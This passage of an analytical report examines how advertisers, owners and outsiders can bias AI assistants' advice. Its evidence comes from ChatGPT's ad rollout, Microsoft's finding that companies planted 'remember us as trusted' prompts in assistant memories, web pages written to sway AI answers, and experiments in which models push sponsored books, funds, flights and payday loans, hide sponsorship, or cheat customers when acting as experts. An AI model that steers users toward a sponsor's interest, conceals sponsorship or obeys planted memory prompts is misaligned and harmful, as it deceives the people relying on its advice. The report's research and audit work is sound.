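Sellers can capture online reviews by supplying their own reviewers, although reviews written by thousands of independent customers might seem harder to capture than a magazine. Brinkley did the same with testimonials in the 1920s. Solon MacNab, an Indianapolis streetcar driver who had received goat glands, sent him a grateful letter and two photographs. Brinkley sent MacNab $100 and later hired him at $30 a week. MacNab wrote nearly a hundred testimonials and answered letters from men who were considering the operation. His employers told him to say, if anyone asked, that they were paying him to write advertisements, not to answer inquiries.

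Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found a way to estimate how many hotel reviews are fake without identifying any single one. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia only accepted reviews from people who had booked a room through the site. Fake reviews were therefore much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor. A hotel's ratings should look better there than on Expedia if its owner was praising it under false names, and worse if a neighbouring hotel was attacking it.

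The difference was greatest where the incentive to cheat was strongest. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. Chains have more to lose, because a scandal at one hotel can damage the reputation of all the others. These results support the argument that owners with a valuable reputation are less likely to cheat, at least when they think they might be caught.

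*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers used private Facebook groups to offer refunds to customers who bought the product and gave it five stars. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. When they stopped, the average rating fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products.

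Those one-star reviews are evidence against a defence of fake reviews that resembles Coase's defence of payola. If mainly good products had bought reviews to get noticed in a crowded market, real customers should have been satisfied, but many were disappointed. They could report this because most buyers of a phone charger or headphones soon discover whether the product works.

### Songs, medicines and funds

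Maloney compares disc jockeys with doctors who take money from drug companies. Radio listeners know within a few plays whether they like a song. If a disc jockey plays too many bad ones, they change stations, and the station's owner sees the audience shrink. Patients have a much harder time judging a treatment, because a doctor can always tell them that they would be worse without it. Maloney concludes that reputation restrains disc jockeys more reliably than it restrains doctors.

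A bad song also does little harm, since a listener loses only three minutes, or the price of the record if they buy it. Payola still lasted for more than a century, despite agreements, prosecutions and a federal law. It could last because a record company only needed the station to choose its song over another that listeners would have liked about as much, and listeners can't notice the absence of a song they have never heard.

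With medicines and funds, much worse advice can go unnoticed. Some of Brinkley's patients recovered on their own, as many sick people do, and could easily have credited Number 60. Like the saver with the more expensive index fund, they had no reason to question the advice. Coase's argument that bidding favours quality depends on buyers rejecting what they don't like. When they can't judge what they have bought, the highest bidder may be the seller with the largest profit on each sale, such as a druggist selling aspirin for $5.

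If an AI assistant recommends a dull sponsored song, the user will probably skip it, but the same user might take a sponsored vitamin supplement every morning for ten years without knowing whether it works.

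## How AI assistants come under outside influence

An AI assistant can be influenced at more points than a radio station, where a record company had to pay somebody on the staff to influence listeners. If the owner of a small firm asks an assistant which accounting program to buy, the answer depends on the text the model learned from, the web pages it looks up, what it has stored about this user, and instructions from the company that runs it. An advertisement may also appear next to the answer.

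| Stage | Who can influence it | Cost to an outsider | Could the user tell? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The owner, and anyone who publishes a lot online | High, with an uncertain result | No | A state has probably tried; the effect is disputed |
| Retrieval | The owner, and anyone with a web page | Low | Partly, from the sources cited | Experiments show an effect |
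| Memory | The owner, and anyone whose link the user clicks | Almost nothing | Yes, by checking the stored memories | Dozens of companies have tried |
| System instructions | The owner | Whatever the owner charges | Rarely | Most models complied in a test |
| Displayed answer | The owner, and advertisers who pay it | The price of an ad | Yes, if the owner labels ads | Ads are common, and the documented ones are separate from answers |

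A seller can publish praise for its program, hoping that a future model will learn from it. But the seller doesn't know whether the model's owner will use the text, and may wait months for the next model. The owner chooses the training data and could build in a preference for a partner's product. The user wouldn't see either kind of influence and could easily attribute the recommendation to the brand's fame.

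System instructions are text that a company gives a model before the conversation starts, and users don't normally see them. One sentence can be enough to make the model favour a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which Wu and colleagues nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight. Most models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. This shows that an assistant's owner could easily steer its advice, but it doesn't show that any owner does.

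### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising in chatbots "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they would appear below answers for free users and subscribers to the $8-a-month Go plan. The first test began in the United States on 9 February, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Digiday reported that advertisers paid $60 per thousand views, while Meta often charged less than $20.

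From May, OpenAI made the ads easier to buy by letting businesses place them without an agency and pay only for clicks, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion on 31 August, from tens of thousands of advertisers. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

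Ad revenue of a billion dollars a year is far below the pace OpenAI needs to reach its goal of $2.5 billion in 2026, reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). It is also less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, though many of them pay for an ad-free plan or live where ads had only just arrived. A single $10 commission for steering a user would bring in more than showing ads to the average user for ten years. Free users are worth more than their ad revenue if some of them later subscribe.

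### How OpenAI chooses an ad

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In such an auction, the platform usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. Suppose someone asks for help with dinner. A meal-kit company bids $5 a click and scores 0.5, while a grocer bids $4 and scores 0.9. The grocer wins by 3.6 to 2.5 and pays $2.78 a click, the lowest bid that would still have won. OpenAI advises advertisers to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

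The relevance score depends on the conversation, the ad and the page the ad links to. In the first American test, OpenAI also used people's past chats. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a narrower rule that OpenAI set out in August. Until a user agrees to personalised ads, OpenAI uses only the current topic, the user's rough location and the type of device. The practice differs between countries.

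OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers cannot read conversations. EconoTimes reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies. One language model interprets the chat and nominates possible ads while ChatGPT writes its answer. The conversation therefore influences which ads appear.

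This separation prevents an advertiser from buying a place in the answer. OpenAI still has an interest in conversations that lead to purchases, since a user is less likely to click on an ad if ChatGPT advises them to keep their old laptop. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage buying, but a user who saw only clearly labelled ads couldn't tell if it had.

### Health, finance and Sponsored Agents

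In February, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations on sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. These include some of the subjects on which users are least able to check advice. By August it accepted some health and finance ads, and it had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. OpenAI still says it keeps ads out of sensitive contexts, so it can accept a health advertiser without showing its ads beside medical questions. But rules that change this often are weak protection for people who rely on an assistant for years.

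OpenAI began testing a new kind of ad in September. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, users who click on the ad can chat with a "Sponsored Agent", an AI agent that the advertiser pays for. They can ask it about a product's specifications or uses. Choi (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's original conversation. Only some American advertisers took part at first.

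A Sponsored Agent resembles a salesperson in a shop, whose loyalties most customers understand. But the conversation takes place inside ChatGPT, so some users may trust the agent the way they trust ChatGPT's ordinary answers. They may also tell it more than they would type into a company's website.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to try new ad formats. Online shops earned much less per visit from ChatGPT ads than from Google search ads, according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). To match the return on a Google ad, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26, but one advertiser paid $1.72. One account is weak evidence of the average price, and OpenAI cites another advertiser whose sales were three times its spending. If Rijo's figures are typical, though, advertisers will either pay less or want ads that sell more.

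### Who sees the ads

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss their audit of who sees the ads. With Ro Encarnación, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, or about one ad for every 35 conversations.

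Accounts linked to lower-income areas were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2 percent for each extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18 percent for each extra $10,000. The researchers couldn't establish why. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated conversations may have differed. They found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

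The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and retail and information businesses placed about 57 percent of them. But a visually separate ad can still affect the answer. To test for that, researchers would have to ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations.

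Ads are much more common when someone is ready to buy. *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, by the marketing company Evertune, reports ads in 72 percent of responses to prompts with phrases such as "best deals" or "under $300". Ads appeared less often for questions about quality, such as which lender had the best customer service.

### What other companies promise

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared companies' official statements as of May 2026.

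| Assistant or service | Paid advertising | What the company says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Ads can appear above or below the AI summary and, in some countries, within it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Ads appear below the answer, and an "ad voice" explains their connection to the conversation |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in chats | Meta may use conversations to choose the ads people see on its other services |
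| Perplexity | Not in product listings | Users can buy products directly, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No | Anthropic promises no sponsored links, no advertiser influence and no unsolicited product placement |

Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, and Qiu and Mei found no official description of any there in May. But the AI summaries above Google's search results do carry ads. Amazon has a more direct interest because it runs a shop as well as an assistant. In July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising could help people discover products in conversations with Alexa+ and bring in revenue.

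Anthropic has made its refusal to run ads a selling point, and mocked ads in AI in a Super Bowl commercial. It has less need of advertisers because it earns money from subscriptions and business customers. But its promise is only a company policy, and such policies can change quickly, as OpenAI's did after Altman called ads a last resort.

Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented service that auctions space inside the text of an answer. So far, researchers have only proposed such auctions, including one in which advertisers bid to influence the choice of each word. But a company that secretly sold influence over its answers would not document it, so official statements can't rule this out.

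### What advertising pays for

The main argument for ads is that they pay for the use of assistants by people who can't or won't subscribe. Running these models is expensive, and OpenAI argues that ads let it offer better free and cheap plans. At the start of the American test, free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Someone who can't afford a financial adviser may be much better off with an assistant that shows ads than with no assistant.

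Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled this trade-off for a company without competitors. It chooses the quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. Users differ in how much they value quality, which the model represents by a number θ between 0 and 1. The company can't observe θ, so a good cheap plan may attract people who would otherwise have paid for an expensive one. It therefore values serving a user at less than θ:

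θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users who value quality less than this user does, and f(θ) measures how many users are close to θ. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half, so a company that sold only subscriptions would offer them nothing useful.

Advertising can make some users worth serving, since better answers also bring in more ad revenue, and some users of the plans with the most ads gain as a result. But plans with some ads become worse than they would be without advertising, which lets the company charge more for the ad-free plan. Suppose the ad-free plan is worth $30 a month to a subscriber, and a middle plan is worth $8 more to her than its price. The company can charge her at most $22 for the ad-free plan, because above that price she would choose the middle plan. If ads make the middle plan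 worth $3 less to her, the company can charge $25 for the same ad-free service.

Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit. A moderate limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, while a ban removes the advertising revenue that pays for them. In a market with several good assistants, subscribers could switch to a rival, so any price increase would probably be smaller.

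The model assumes that ads make the service less useful, either because sponsorship steers recommendations or because users trust the assistant less and tell it less. If OpenAI keeps its promise, only the second problem arises. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27 percent said they would be less willing to use personalisation if their assistant introduced ads. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust, but published no figures.

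### Companies that planted recommendations in memory

Many assistants now store facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to add themselves to these memories. Its security researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in industries including health, finance and law.

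The companies hid their requests behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also included complete marketing copy. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

Planting a memory in a user's assistant is a clear attempt at capture, because a trick that works once can affect advice for months. A user who clicked a button on a financial blog in March may get that blog's opinion of a pension fund in October, long after forgetting the click. Users can usually find and delete a planted memory in the assistant's settings, which they can't do with the effects of training data.

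Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier, because defences had changed. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells both an assistant and security software, but it published examples of the requests and explained how it had found them.

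Free software makes the technique easy to use. When an attempt costs almost nothing, rather than the bank's $3 million in the earlier illustration, a company may try it even if hardly anyone trusts the assistant. Trust then has little effect on whether companies try, but it still affects how much harm they do if they succeed.

### Web pages written for assistants

A company can also try to get its own web pages into an assistant's answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation, which resembles helping websites rank higher in search results. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), cited by Qiu and Mei, tested ways of rewriting pages and found that the best raised a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40 percent, with added quotations and statistics working well. They measured visibility by how much of the answer drew on the page and how prominently, so the result doesn't show that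 readers bought anything.

Some of this helps people as well as machines, as when a software company adds its prices and a list of features to its page. But a company can also gain attention by rewriting its page without improving the product. Qiu and Mei also cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues (2026) with AI agents that shop for users. The agents' choices depended partly on a product's position on the page, and sellers could gain market share by changing the product's description.

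Users can check the pages an assistant cites, but not any better pages it left out. Companies rarely say how much they spend on writing content aimed at assistants. The work can be as cheap as editing a product description, so small sellers can afford it. Advertisers also reach AI agents through the outside tools those agents use, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers that deliver ads this way.

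States can use the same opening. A network of about 150 pro-Russian websites, known as Pravda, published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, though few people read them. Many researchers suspect that the articles are meant mainly for search engines and AI models. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

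Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. In their test of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on subjects that better sources hardly covered. Part of the difference is probably because NewsGuard included questions that assumed the false story was true or asked for help spreading it. The Pravda sites seem to have the most influence where they have little competition. The seller of an obscure supplement might benefit in the same way if almost all the pages about the supplement were its own.

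### Whether attempts have grown with use

Open, paid attempts to influence ChatGPT's users have grown. OpenAI had no advertisers at the start of 2026 and tens of thousands by the end of August, but most of this growth probably came from its decision to sell ads, first in one country and then in dozens. According to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, OpenAI has since turned to two advertising technology companies to fill empty ad space, which doesn't suggest that demand exceeds supply.

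Hidden attempts to influence AI assistants are harder to count. Microsoft called the planting of memories in assistants a growing trend but gave no earlier figure. The practice must have grown from nothing, because assistants once had no memories to manipulate. A second count using the same method would show whether it is still growing.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) argues that the incentive to influence AI systems grows as people come to depend on them. The events of 2026 fit that argument, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that advertisers go wherever there are many people. People can use an assistant more without trusting it more, because it is free, quick or built into their phone.

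As more people use an AI assistant, the reward for manipulating it can rise even if trust in it falls. Suppose the number of users doubles while the share who follow its advice falls from 40 to 30 percent. The number of people following the advice still rises by half, and so does an outsider's possible gain.

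## Experiments with AI advisors that have something to sell

An assistant's large audience is worth more to an outsider if people follow the assistant's advice even when that advice is biased. Several research teams have tested whether people do so by giving an assistant something to sell and recording what its users chose. Other teams have given an AI model the expert's role in a credence goods market, where it can cheat customers directly.

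### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and the rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would have had a 20 percent chance of picking a sponsored book.

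Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. The detection score below is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
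| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had little effect on participants' choices, whether on a search page or in a chat. But instructing the assistant to persuade changed the choices of about 34 in every 100 participants compared with the neutral assistant, or nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The bank in the earlier illustration needed only 30 percent of users to follow the advice, though people probably take advice about a free novel more readily than advice about their savings.

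The assistants often steered users toward sponsored books by playing down the alternatives. They wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached warnings to the unsponsored books. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these warnings, but the warnings may not have been the cause, because the models picked their own tactics. The assistants rarely made things up, so a user who checked every claim would have found few errors.

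With the warning and labels, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The warning and labels may still have helped, because the data also fit a reduction of about 12 points, and Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one. Even so, more than half of the participants who were warned that the assistant would promote some books chose a sponsored one. They could see which books were sponsored, but the assistant kept giving them reasons to want those books.

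Hiding the persuasion made it less noticeable but also less effective. When the assistant didn't hide its aim, 22 percent of participants noticed some bias, compared with 15 percent when it did. The published scores imply that about 10 percent also reported bias when the assistant only put sponsored books first. Compared with that version, undisguised persuasion changed 34 choices per 100 participants and made 13 more people suspicious, while hidden persuasion changed 14 choices and made 5 more suspicious. In both cases, roughly one more person became suspicious for every three choices changed, so an owner worried about losing users would gain little by hiding the persuasion. Ordinary users would probably notice less either way, since nobody asks them about bias after each purchase.

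Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Roughly a third kept the book in every version, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the persuasion created real conviction. But two thirds took the dollar even though the books in the catalogue had an average price of $7.40, which shows how little most participants had at stake. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Among participants exposed to persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share hardly changed among those who had used an ordinary search.

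Novels are not credence goods either, because a reader knows within a few chapters whether she likes the book. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books suited readers about as well as the others, and the steering did these readers little harm.

### Choosing a fund that is certain to be worse

An experiment can measure harm only if one option is worse whatever happens. Greubel and colleagues met this condition with their two index funds. In their experiment, 2,300 investors each decided how much of 100 units to put into a fund in each of six periods. The investors then chose between a provider that charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent at the end, and one that charged 6 units per purchase and 3 percent at the end. The first provider is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units per period, and the second is better for anyone who invests more.

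Some investors could ask a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini and instructed to promote one of the two providers, drawn at random. When asked neutrally, the same model picked the better provider 99 percent of the time. Other investors got advice from a human who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better provider.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advice favoured it | Chose the better fund when the advice favoured the worse one |
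|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3, depending on its instructions. Averaged over both instructions, 61 percent of its users chose the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice. A real seller's bias would favour the worse fund more often than the experiment's random instructions did, because expensive funds usually pay more commission.

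People who could choose well alone had only limited protection against bad advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88 percent chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. People who invested less had more to gain from honest help. Only 28 percent of them chose correctly alone, but 74 to 86 percent did when a chatbot promoted the right fund. The investors who most need help are therefore also poorly placed to tell whether an assistant is honest.

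Users of the bank's chatbot knew that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make users more sceptical, but they followed the advice as closely as the other chatbot's users did. However, they didn't know how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it, so they couldn't tell which way to correct the advice, and the only sensible response was to rely on it less. A notice that the bank earned more from one named fund would have been more useful, but the experiment did not test one.

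Investors also knew about the human advisers' bonus, and human advice influenced them less than the chatbot's did. Switching from good to bad advice changed the share of good choices by 31 percentage points with untrained advisers, 44 with professionals and 55 with the bank's chatbot. The result for professionals is less certain because it comes from only 200 investors and the advisers reported their own profession.

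It isn't clear why the chatbot persuaded more people. The human and chatbot conversations had about the same number of messages, and both humans and chatbots argued mostly about fees. When GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness on a scale of 1 to 9, the AI advice averaged 6.2 and the human advice 4.7. But the same model had written the AI advice, and it may give higher ratings to its own style.

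The investors had little reason to work hard on the problem. Under the experiment's payment formula, someone who invested everything lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse fund, and nobody could expect to lose more than about 9 pence. People choosing a real pension might take more care, though they would also face more complicated fees.

### Advertisements worked into ordinary answers

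People also use assistants for tasks in which they aren't choosing a product, such as writing a cover letter or planning meals. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked brand names into its answers to such requests. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one that put a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer containing an ad. They believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked for a diet and exercise plan and got a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

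About half of the participants who used the labelled version said they had not noticed the label, and only a handful clicked on it. More tried to control the ads by asking the chatbot about them or telling it to stop. In the versions with ads, between 67 and 88 percent of participants noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions, including one who said it "felt like it was just giving suggestions".

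Unlabelled ads did not make people like the answers less. Participants whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the study, rated answers with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than answers without ads, perhaps because a named app seemed more useful than general advice to count calories. Labelling the ads reduced trust, and many participants called the ads manipulative once they knew about them.

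Only about 30 people used each combination of model and version, so the differences in ratings are imprecise. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity, almost eight times per conversation, and Tang and colleagues note that people might find rarer ads harder to spot. They measured opinions but not purchases, so their study can't show how much the ads would have sold. Its results would matter most if a chatbot's owner, such as OpenAI, moved its ads from below the answers into the answers themselves.

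### How models respond to a sponsor

An owner can steer users only if its model follows the instruction to do so. In the flight experiment from *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggested that models give priority to sponsoring airlines, but left the decision to the models. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. These differences suggest that training affects how readily a model sacrifices the user's interest.

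On average, models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose details suggested a high income (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). This might reflect consideration for poorer travellers, who can less easily afford a bad choice, but a model's owner could exploit the same sensitivity to charge people as much as they can pay.

A model that rarely steers users toward sponsored products may still not disclose the sponsorship when it mentions one. In a second test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored alternative, it did not disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5.1. In another test, the user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 recommended them 71 percent of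 the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these tests on twelve models, ten of which were not in the original study. Two older OpenAI models named payday loans or lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 96 percent of theirs. The flight results were similar but not identical to the original ones. GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, while the original figures imply about 71 percent, perhaps because OpenAI had since changed the model.

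The replication also shows that such percentages can depend heavily on how the answers are graded. In an early run, only 4.7 percent of answers seemed to favour the sponsored flight, where the original study implied about 65 percent for one of the models. The figure was wrong because the AI model grading the answers reached its output limit before giving a grade. After the correction, the replication still found that many models follow a sponsor's wishes, but small differences between models mean little.

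Users in the flight test could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the share of sponsored recommendations from 47 to 1 percent for the ten newer models and from 53 percent to zero for the two from OpenAI. This worked for flights because the model had both prices and the user could read them off the table. It would help less with a full-body scan, where the best choice may be no scan and the user can't judge the table's claims about medical benefit.

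### An AI expert with human customers

In all these tests, the user or the model only had to choose a product. An expert in a credence goods market also decides which treatment to provide and what to charge. Erlei gave that role to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single round, using the standard numbers from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. The AI experts had instructions to earn as much as possible for the person they played for. Their customers were people playing for money, and Erlei compared these customers with those of human experts.

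With no rule, 66 percent of customers visited a human expert, but only 44 to 50 percent visited an AI expert. Customers had good reason to be wary of the AI experts, which always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. About 70 percent of the human experts planned to treat every customer honestly. Markets with human experts achieved 61 percent of the highest possible income, compared with 37 or 38 percent for markets with AI experts.

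Liability removed this gap. Customers visited AI and human experts equally often, and both kinds of market achieved about 84 percent of the possible income. Liability made sure that customers got a working repair, but it did not limit prices, so how much customers gained depended on competition. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the AI experts charged everybody 8 points. A group of four customers earned about 7.6 points in total, compared with 10.1 with human experts and 6.4 if they visited no expert. The four AI experts together earned 12.4 points, more than twice as much as human experts. In the third version, the AI experts charged 6 points, and customers earned 13.7.

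Verifiability did not ensure honest treatment. One version of the AI expert had seen data from human markets and posted prices of 4 and 8 points, which earn the same markup on both treatments. It attracted as many customers as human experts did, but it gave all of them the cheap treatment, even though it gained nothing from this. The theory assumes that experts who earn the same either way choose the honest treatment, but this model had instructions to care only about its own side's earnings. If an assistant's owner earns the same from every recommendation, the owner has no motive to steer users, but the assistant may still give bad advice.

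### Publishing what the model is trying to do

Erlei then let human experts delegate their decisions to the model and choose its aim, and a large majority did. More than half of those who delegated chose an aim that took account of the customer, usually to maximise the joint earnings of expert and customer. In some markets, but not in others, customers could see each model's aim before choosing an expert.

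Publishing the aims, with no other rule in place, raised the share of customers who visited an expert from 66 to 80 percent and the market's income from 52 to 74 percent of what was possible. The share of customers who picked a model that served only the expert fell from 53 to 11 percent, while the share who picked one that maximised joint earnings rose from 20 to 58 percent.

Disclosure worked much better here than in the experiment with the bank's chatbot. Customers learned whose interests each model served and could choose a competing model with a better objective. The bank's customers knew only that the bank had a stake in the advice, and they had no other advisor to turn to.

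The published aims were also always true, because the experimenters controlled them. A real owner could announce a generous aim and give its model a selfish one, and Erlei expects customers to dismiss such announcements unless somebody enforces them. The owner would have a reason to mislead customers this way. With no rule and no disclosure, experts earned the most, 1.9 points on average, when every available model served only the expert. They earned 1.5 points when they could choose the aim and customers could see it.

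### AI models on both sides of the market

People may soon send an AI model to deal with the expert's AI model. Erlei and Meub simulated this with GPT-5.1 in both roles, in markets that lasted either one round or sixteen. They gave the experts one of three aims or no stated aim. The table shows how often experts undertreated customers with big problems in the sixteen-round markets, next to the human results from 2011. All these markets had competition but no liability.

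| Expert | No rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated aim | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness between both sides | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, joint earnings | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The stated aim mattered far more than verifiability or reputation. A model with no stated aim cheated almost as consistently as one told to be selfish, and a single sentence about fairness nearly ended undertreatment. That sentence also led to some overtreatment, probably for the same reason that the human experts who disliked earning less than their customers overtreated.

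The wording of the task probably explains much of the cheating when the model had no stated aim. The instructions called the two sides Player A and Player B, asked the model to find a strategy, and said it had no legal obligation to solve the other player's problem. They didn't mention patients or broken cars, and measured success only in points. Human experts in Erlei's experiment saw similarly neutral instructions and mostly stayed honest, so people seem to bring to such a game a concern for fairness that the model did not apply unprompted. Neither study tested which part of the instructions mattered. Researchers could find out by calling the players doctor and patient, or by leaving out the remark about legal obligations.

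Experts that care about the customer can also charge too little to stay in business. In the one-round market with no rule, experts that maximised joint earnings charged on average 2 points for the cheap treatment and 6 for the expensive one, which only covered their costs. With verifiability they charged 2 and 3, so they lost 3 points on every big problem. Experts that aimed for fairness charged more and, over sixteen rounds with verifiability, made a small profit.

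### Why the customer models missed the incentives

The customer models responded mainly to prices. In the one-round markets with verifiability, selfish experts charged 5 and 9 points on average, a markup of 3 on either treatment. Experts with no stated aim charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. In theory, the selfish experts' offer was worth 3 points to a customer and the other offer only 1, less than the 1.6 points from not buying. Every customer refused the selfish experts' offer and accepted the other. The selfish experts would have cheated even at equal markups, but customers who foresaw cheating would have refused both offers.

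Customers can see a price directly, but to work out an expert's motive they have to compare two markups and predict what the expert will do. A low price also limits their loss even if the expert cheats. Many human customers in the 2011 experiment chose by price too, and learned little from experience.

Over sixteen rounds, experts cut their prices and most customer models began to buy, but the customers did not punish cheating enough to stop it. They also tended to choose the same expert. In the market with no rule, an expert that attracted any customers had about three of the four, compared with one or two in human markets. If millions of people used the same model to choose an insurer, one misleading offer could win most of them at once.

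These results are weak evidence of how reputation affects earnings. With selfish experts and no rule, total earnings averaged about 15 points a round without reputation and 10 with it. But if half of the problems are big, experts who undertreat every big one can produce only 12 points a round on average, so the markets that averaged 15 seem to have had more small problems by chance.

Liability again solved the main problem, at least in the one-round markets. Experts could not undertreat, and all the customer models bought. Selfish experts and those with no stated aim charged 8 points for either treatment, which left customers only slightly better off than if they had stayed out of the market.

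### Trust among strangers

None of these experiments varied how much people trusted the assistant over time. Participants typically spent 11 minutes on the book experiment, 14 on the fund experiment and 28 on the one with ads in ordinary answers. Those who used a chatbot had no history with it, though some may have transferred trust from ChatGPT or another assistant they already used.

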